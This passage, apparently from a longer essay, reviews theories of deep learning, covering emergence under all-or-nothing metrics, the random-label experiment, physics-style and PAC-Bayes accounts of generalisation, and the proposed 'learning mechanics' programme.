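Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring often creates the jump. If a ten-token answer earns credit only when every token is correct, and each token is independently correct with probability p, the score is p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic of GPT-3 models by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement became smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under just two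 all-or-nothing metrics.

All-or-nothing scoring can also produce an apparent data collapse. If each token is correct with probability p, the score for an answer of length L is p^L, which for long answers is close to exp(−L(1 − p)). Scores for different lengths therefore fall on a single curve when plotted against L(1 − p). Plotted against p, they rise more steeply near p = 1 as L grows. Neither effect comes from collective behaviour in the network, because the tokens in this example are independent.

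The reply covers jumps that vanish under a smoother score, but it does not show that every jump will. Researchers still dispute the remaining jumps, as Chen and colleagues note. In 2025, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues proposed treating emergence as percolation, in which many small clusters suddenly join into a large one as links accumulate. They studied transformers trained on an artificial language, which let them control how the pieces of a task combine. Showing the same for a commercial language model would require many models that differ only in size, and an order parameter other than a test score.

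### Transitions in generated text

In *Critical Phase Transition in Large Language Models* (2024), Kai Nakaishi, Yoshihiko Nishikawa and Koji Hukushima looked for a phase transition in the text a trained model produces. They generated text at different sampling temperatures and replaced the words with their parts of speech. The text was repetitive at low temperatures and often incomprehensible at high ones. Between the two, correlations between distant words fell off as a power of the distance, as they do at the critical point of a magnet and in natural language.

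A model with a fixed context window cannot have a sharp transition of this kind. The probabilities of the next token depend only on the tokens in the window, and the softmax gives every token some probability at any temperature above zero, so any window of text can eventually follow any other. Standard results on Markov chains then imply that the long-run statistics vary smoothly with temperature and that correlations eventually fall exponentially. The power law can hold only up to some finite distance, although in a model with a long window that distance may exceed the length of any text the researchers generate.

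The transition could still be exact in the limit of infinitely long context windows. Comparing models with windows of different lengths would test this. Even an exact transition would be a property of text sampled one token at a time, which does not follow a Boltzmann distribution over whole texts. It also would not show how the model learned, because the trained weights stay fixed while the temperature varies.

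## Whether a physical law can explain generalisation

An explanation of generalisation has to distinguish networks that do well on new examples from networks that fit only their training data. Networks of the second kind are easy to produce without changing the architecture or the training method.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, then replaced the label of every training photograph with a random category and trained again. The architecture, the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule stayed the same. These are the results without weight decay or data augmentation:

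| Network | Weights | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.8% | 100% / 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.1% | 99.8% / 9.9% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100% / 50.5% | 99.3% / 10.6% |

With ten categories, random guessing is right 10% of the time. The networks memorised the random labels and learned nothing that helped them classify new photographs. Memorising took longer than ordinary training, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. A larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million ImageNet photographs with random labels from 1,000 categories.

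Any formula for generalisation that depends only on the architecture, the optimiser, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of examples gives the same value for both Inception runs. Their test accuracies differ by 76 points, so the formula is wrong about at least one of them. Zhang and colleagues made this argument against older statistical theory. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. For these networks it is close to its maximum, where the bounds based on it place no useful limit on test error. Regularisation doesn't fix the older theory either, since switching off both augmentation and weight decay lowered the Inception network's test accuracy by only about three points.

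The same argument rules out some physical explanations. The ratio of learning rate to batch size was identical in the two runs, so a high effective temperature cannot by itself explain why one of them generalised. Neither can a bias towards simple functions, because the network had the same bias both times. Learning the structure of the inputs is not enough either. Both runs used the same photographs, but in one the labels had no relation to them. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that networks learn properties of the images even from random labels, and that this can speed up or improve later training.

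### Data inside the energy function

A physicist can reply that statistical mechanics already accounts for the data, because the energy is the loss on a particular training set. Changing the labels changes both the energy function and the free energy. Gardner's method gave different results for a perceptron with random labels and one with labels from a teacher, at the same temperature.

The reply is correct, but the free energy distinguishes the two cases by how well the learner predicts each new label. Each new example multiplies Z by the probability that the learner gave to the right answer, so the share of random networks that fit a whole data set is the product of these probabilities. Valle Pérez and colleagues' estimate of that share for handwritten digits implies an average probability of 87% per label, against 50% for coin-flip labels.

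The free energy passes the random-label test only because it adds up how well the learner predicted each example before seeing it. Explaining good predictions by a low free energy is therefore nearly circular. No principle of thermodynamics helps explain why a random network that fits a few hundred real digits usually gets the next one right. That depends on whether the functions such a network is most likely to compute resemble the rule behind the labels. Skalse makes the same kind of objection to singular learning theory.

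The physics lets theorists derive consequences of an assumption about the data that nobody could see by inspection, such as the point at which the binary perceptron's error drops to zero or the learning curve of a kernel. But the theorists have to supply the assumption itself, by specifying the teacher or the make-up of the target.

### Whether the laws of nature make data easy to learn

Physics may also supply the assumption. There are 256^1,000,000 possible greyscale pictures with a million pixels and 256 levels of brightness, so an arbitrary function that gives the probability that each one shows a cat would take that many numbers to specify. Yet neural networks perform this task with thousands or millions of weights. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) argues that this is possible because the functions people care about belong to a tiny minority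 that both the laws of physics and neural networks favour.

They begin by writing Bayes' theorem in Boltzmann form. The probability of category y for picture x is proportional to exp(−H_y(x) − μ_y), where H_y(x) is −ln p(x|y) and μ_y is −ln p(y). Like the energies of the bent coin, these are defined from the probabilities, so this step has no physical content. The physical claim is that H resembles the energy functions of physics, which are usually polynomials of degree two to four, are local (only neighbours interact), and have symmetries. These properties greatly reduce the number of coefficients. For 1,000 successive readings of air pressure from a microphone, a general polynomial of degree two has about 500,000 coefficients. It has a few thousand if only neighbouring readings interact, and three if the rule is also the same at every moment.

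Neural networks can express such polynomials with few units. Lin and colleagues prove that four hidden units can multiply two numbers to any desired accuracy. A deep network can multiply 20 numbers pair by pair with about 80 units, plus some that copy values from layer to layer, while a network with a single hidden layer needs at least 2^20 units, about a million. Many natural processes also produce their results in stages. For example, an animal's species determines its shape and colouring, and these, together with the lighting and camera angle, determine what a photograph of it looks like. A deep network can reverse these stages one at a time.

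The argument shows that a small network for the task is likely to exist. Lin and colleagues say that they address what networks can express and how large they must be to do so, not how well they learn. Even if a good small network exists, training could find one of the many others that fit the same examples. They also concede that simplicity is easily lost, since hiding some spins of a simple magnet generally makes the distribution of the rest complicated. A short generating process does not guarantee an easy task either. A cipher is a short program that runs on ordinary physical machines, but its designers intend its output to look random to any learner.

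The random-label experiment is evidence against the broad form of the claim, because the photographs obeyed the laws of physics in both runs. *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (2016) argues more generally that the function to be learned depends on the task as well as the image. It also questions whether locality at every scale follows from the energy functions of physics, and suggests instead that local algorithms are good enough for the problems that mattered in evolution. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a physicist's thesis in the same spirit but with a broader subject, proposes that networks exploit two principles, locality and compositionality (building complex things from simpler parts).

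The philosophers Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) raise a different objection in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. They find it hard to believe the general claim that the world is simple. The success of machine learning might be evidence for that claim, but then the claim cannot also explain the success. They suggest looking at how people make data sets. People chose CIFAR-10's ten categories, what belonged in each and which pictures to keep, and those choices may be part of the reason the data contain simple patterns. This explains less about text collected from the internet, which people do little more than gather. If the philosophers are right, the reason data are easy to learn varies between domains, which is not what one would expect if a physical law were responsible.

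### The case that ordinary theory is enough

Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that little is left for a new theory to explain. His simplest example is a polynomial of order 150, fitted with a penalty of γ^j w_j² on the coefficient of x^j, where γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, a coefficient on x^10 is penalised 1,024 times as heavily as a constant term of the same size. The fitted polynomial therefore uses high-order terms only when the data require them. It fits structured data sensibly but can also fit pure noise exactly, just as neural networks can fit random labels. Wilson calls this preference for low orders a soft inductive bias because it favours some solutions without ruling any out.

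Wilson also reproduces the result on real images with a Gaussian process. With the right kernel, this method makes the same predictions as an infinitely wide network with random weights. It fits CIFAR-10 perfectly even when some labels are random, but its accuracy on new images falls steadily as the share of random labels grows. The marginal likelihood, another name for the evidence, falls too.

His formal argument uses bounds that are decades old. Before seeing the data, give every possible function h a prior probability P(h). For n training examples and an error rate between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ every function satisfies

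true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A file format supplies a prior under which a function that takes C bits to store has ln(1/P) of at most about C ln 2 + 2 ln C. If n is 50,000 and δ is 5%, a network that fits the training data and compresses to one kilobyte has a true error of at most 24%. At 100 kilobytes the formula gives 235%, which guarantees nothing. The formula also gives no useful bound for memorised random labels. The prior probabilities of the 10^50,000 ways to label the images sum to 1, so a typical labelling has ln(1/P) of at least about 115,000 and a bound above 100%. For true labels, Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights.

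This guarantee applies whatever optimiser found the network, but it is less clear that it explains generalisation. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the theorem holds for any prior, so a tight bound depends on the networks that fit real data happening to be compressible under the chosen prior. Description length also varies with the language used, and counting parameters is no better a measure of simplicity, since the functions sin(αx) have a single parameter but are infinitely flexible by Vapnik and Chervonenkis's measure. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that explanations now rely on the word "simplicity" where the classical theory relied on a theorem, which proves that the size of a whole family of functions limits the gap between training and test error.

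Wilson states the premise openly, citing evidence that both neural networks and real-world data are biased towards short descriptions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* likewise makes a good bound depend on a prior that aligns with the data. The disagreement is about whether the premise itself needs explaining. It surely does if the aim is to explain why networks generalise, but not if the aim is to certify that a given network will. Wilson's further claim that good solutions take up more volume than bad ones is less well supported, because it relies on sampling experiments whose findings Peleg and Hein partly overturned.

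### One formula for both camps

Wilson's bounds need no physics, and yet they lead to the Boltzmann distribution. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the formula above from a single function to a distribution Q over functions. The quantity ln(1/P(h)) gives way to the divergence KL(Q‖P), the average under Q of log(Q/P). If Q spreads evenly over a thousandth of the prior's volume, the divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9. In a version that Olivier Catoni proved, for losses between 0 and 1, the average true loss is at most

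⟨L⟩ + T (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) + 1/(8nT)

where ⟨L⟩ is the average training loss under Q, and T is any positive number chosen before seeing the data. The best guarantee comes from the Q that minimises ⟨L⟩ + T KL(Q‖P), the average loss plus a penalty for departing from the prior.

To find it, define the distribution

Q*(w) = P(w) exp(−L(w)/T) / Z

with Z as the normaliser. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives L = −T log Q* + T log P − T log Z. Putting this into the quantity to be minimised cancels the terms in log P and leaves

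⟨L⟩ + T KL(Q‖P) = T KL(Q‖Q*) − T log Z

A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The minimum is therefore at Q = Q*, a Boltzmann distribution weighted by the prior, with the training loss as its energy. The minimum value is −T log Z, the free energy. With a uniform prior over N states, KL(Q‖P) is log N − S, so the quantity to be minimised is, up to a constant, ⟨L⟩ − TS, as in physics.

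T is a parameter in the proof that balances a correction term that grows with T against one that shrinks, and nothing in the network is at that temperature. For 50,000 examples, if KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) is 1,000, the bound is tightest at T = 0.00005, where the two terms are 0.05 each. The theorem holds for every Q, including whatever distribution SGD produces, but it does not imply that SGD produces Q*.

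### Jaynes and the question of ownership

In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957), the physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that the Boltzmann distribution can be derived without assuming a heat bath. He reasoned that someone who knows only a system's average energy should choose the distribution with the most entropy, which is the Boltzmann distribution, because any other would assume information they lack. He concluded that one can treat statistical mechanics as a form of statistical inference instead of a physical theory.

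He later illustrated the idea with a die whose average roll is 4.5 instead of 3.5. The maximum-entropy distribution assigns a probability of 34.7% to a six and 5.4% to a one. This is a Boltzmann distribution whose energy is minus the number of spots and whose temperature is about 2.7. A real die with that average might behave quite differently, for example by landing only on four and five, half the time each. The formula gives the most sensible probabilities for someone who knows only the average.

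On this reading, anyone who knows only a network's average training loss may use exp(−L/T)/Z as a best guess about its weights. Kunin and colleagues' finding that the weights of a ResNet-18 spread equally along directions of different curvature would then show that training fixes more than the average loss, without refuting the formula. Jaynes similarly thought a failed prediction in physics would point to undiscovered laws. This makes the formula very hard to refute, and for the same reason it cannot serve as a law that explains what networks do.

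The statistical mechanics of matter also rests on two facts that inference does not supply. First, the laws of motion preserve volume in the space of positions and momenta (Liouville's theorem), which gives physicists a reason to count states by that volume rather than by another measure. Gradient descent shrinks volume as it approaches a minimum, and volume in weight space depends on the coordinates, so someone has to choose the prior, and that choice introduces the bias towards simple functions. Second, bodies in contact reach a common temperature, which a thermometer can measure, whereas under SGD two directions in the same network can keep different effective temperatures indefinitely.

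The derivation is mathematics about balancing an average against an entropy, and it belongs to neither subject. Statisticians use it to choose distributions and prove guarantees. It becomes physics when measurements show that a system follows it at a temperature that has a meaning outside the formula.

### Learning mechanics

Some theorists want to use the methods of physics without relying on this formula. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a "learning mechanics" that would use the equations of training to predict coarse quantities, such as the loss, in typical cases rather than the worst case. They think this is feasible because anyone can write down the update rule and record every weight, which is more than physicists can do with a gas.

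They offer five lines of evidence. Some simplified networks can be solved exactly, such as deep linear networks, which learn the strongest components of a task first. Infinite limits make large networks tractable. Some measured quantities follow simple laws, and the best-known example is test loss, which falls as a power of the amount of data, computation and network size. Theorists have worked out how some training settings should change with scale. Different systems also often behave alike. For example, diffusion models with different architectures generate nearly identical images from the same starting noise.

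The last two lines are the most striking, though the second may reflect the data more than the networks, since the obvious thing the diffusion models share is a training set. The power laws are less helpful than they look because nobody can yet calculate their exponents in advance for realistic settings, which Simon and colleagues list as an open problem. The programme borrows infinite limits and the practice of averaging over many parts from statistical mechanics, but it hardly uses the Boltzmann distribution of the weights.

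They also answer people who doubt that a theory is possible. They respond to the complaint that decades of work have produced none by arguing that the success of deep learning is recent and that major sciences have taken decades to develop. They grant that theory is far from explaining a large language model, but expect an understanding of its building blocks to be useful sooner. Where others want a theory of data instead of a theory of learning, they argue that the field needs both. In response to those who expect AI to understand itself before people do, they say that progress will more likely come from people working with AI, and that human oversight would benefit from a theory people can read.

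*Quick Paper Review*, a critical essay on the programme, calls the last answer the weakest and finds the case for usefulness thin. It grants that some theory will probably emerge, but argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained findings already known, and that its best application, the rules for scaling learning rates, can also come from experiment or simple toy models. Identifying the algorithm a particular network has learned is outside the theory's scope, so even complete success would leave it short of a theory of deep learning.

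A reader commented under the essay that the failure of such sophisticated theory to reach frontier models suggests that the missing complexity lies in the data. The reviewer answered that the random-label experiment had already shown this in 2016, and that generalisation also depends on the learner, since a rock will not generalise whatever data it is given. Both points are right, but they don't settle whether a theory of natural data is possible, and Simon and colleagues do not claim to have one.

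### When a false model still explains

All these theories rest on assumptions that are false of real networks, such as infinite width or uniform noise, but that alone does not disqualify them as explanations. In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), Robert Batterman and Collin Rice discuss a computer model of a fluid in which identical particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid and collide by a few simple rules. No real fluid is like that, yet on a large scale the particles flow as a real fluid does. Batterman and Rice argue that the model explains the flow because it can be shown separately that the details it gets wrong make no difference. Any particles that interact locally, conserve momentum and have enough symmetry will flow that way, whatever their other properties.

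Marc Lange replied in 2015 that this account may reduce to the ordinary one, in which a model explains through the features it shares with the real system. On either view, a theorist who assumes something false about neural networks needs a reason to believe that the false assumption does not affect the behaviour being explained.

Whether an infinitely wide network learns features depends on how its output is scaled. Suppose the output is the sum of the contributions of n hidden units, divided by √n. If all the contributions change in the same direction, each has to change by only 1/√n, or 0.01 for 10,000 units, to change the output by 1. This change vanishes as n grows, which produces the lazy regime that kernel theories describe. If the sum is divided by n instead, each contribution has to change by 1 at any width, so the features keep adapting. Simon and colleagues call this the rich regime.

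The success comes from the rich limit. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how the initial weights and learning rates must scale with width to keep a network in that regime. When they trained transformers of several widths by these rules, the best learning rate was nearly the same for all of them, whereas under the standard rules it fell as the networks grew. Engineers can therefore tune a small model and reuse the settings on a large one. No transformer is infinitely wide, but the experiments show that the best learning rate settles at modest widths, and later work has found evidence that it largely depends on a few statistics that also settle quickly. The limit alone does not show how quickly the rate settles, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge, so the demonstration is partly empirical. It explains how to train networks of different sizes, but not why any of them generalises.

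The lazy limit makes the same false assumption about width, but it does address generalisation and gives exact learning curves. It fails wherever feature learning matters. Rubin and colleagues' networks learned their cubic term from less than a hundredth of the examples that fixed features would have required, so the feature learning that the limit neglects accounts for most of that result. The limit is a fair model for other purposes. It predicted nearly the right error for wide networks on handwritten digits, and there is evidence that language models stay close to it during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a new task. Whether a model is adequate therefore depends on the question it is used to answer.

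Generalisation is hard to explain with a physical law. A physicist can ignore what a fluid's molecules are made of because the flow is the same regardless, but the random-label experiment shows that a theory of generalisation cannot ignore which label goes with which picture. A law would have to compress that information into a few numbers measurable before training. The kernel theory does this with its eigenvalues and the components of the target, but it assumes fixed features. Simon and colleagues leave open what the numbers would be for networks that learn their features from natural data.
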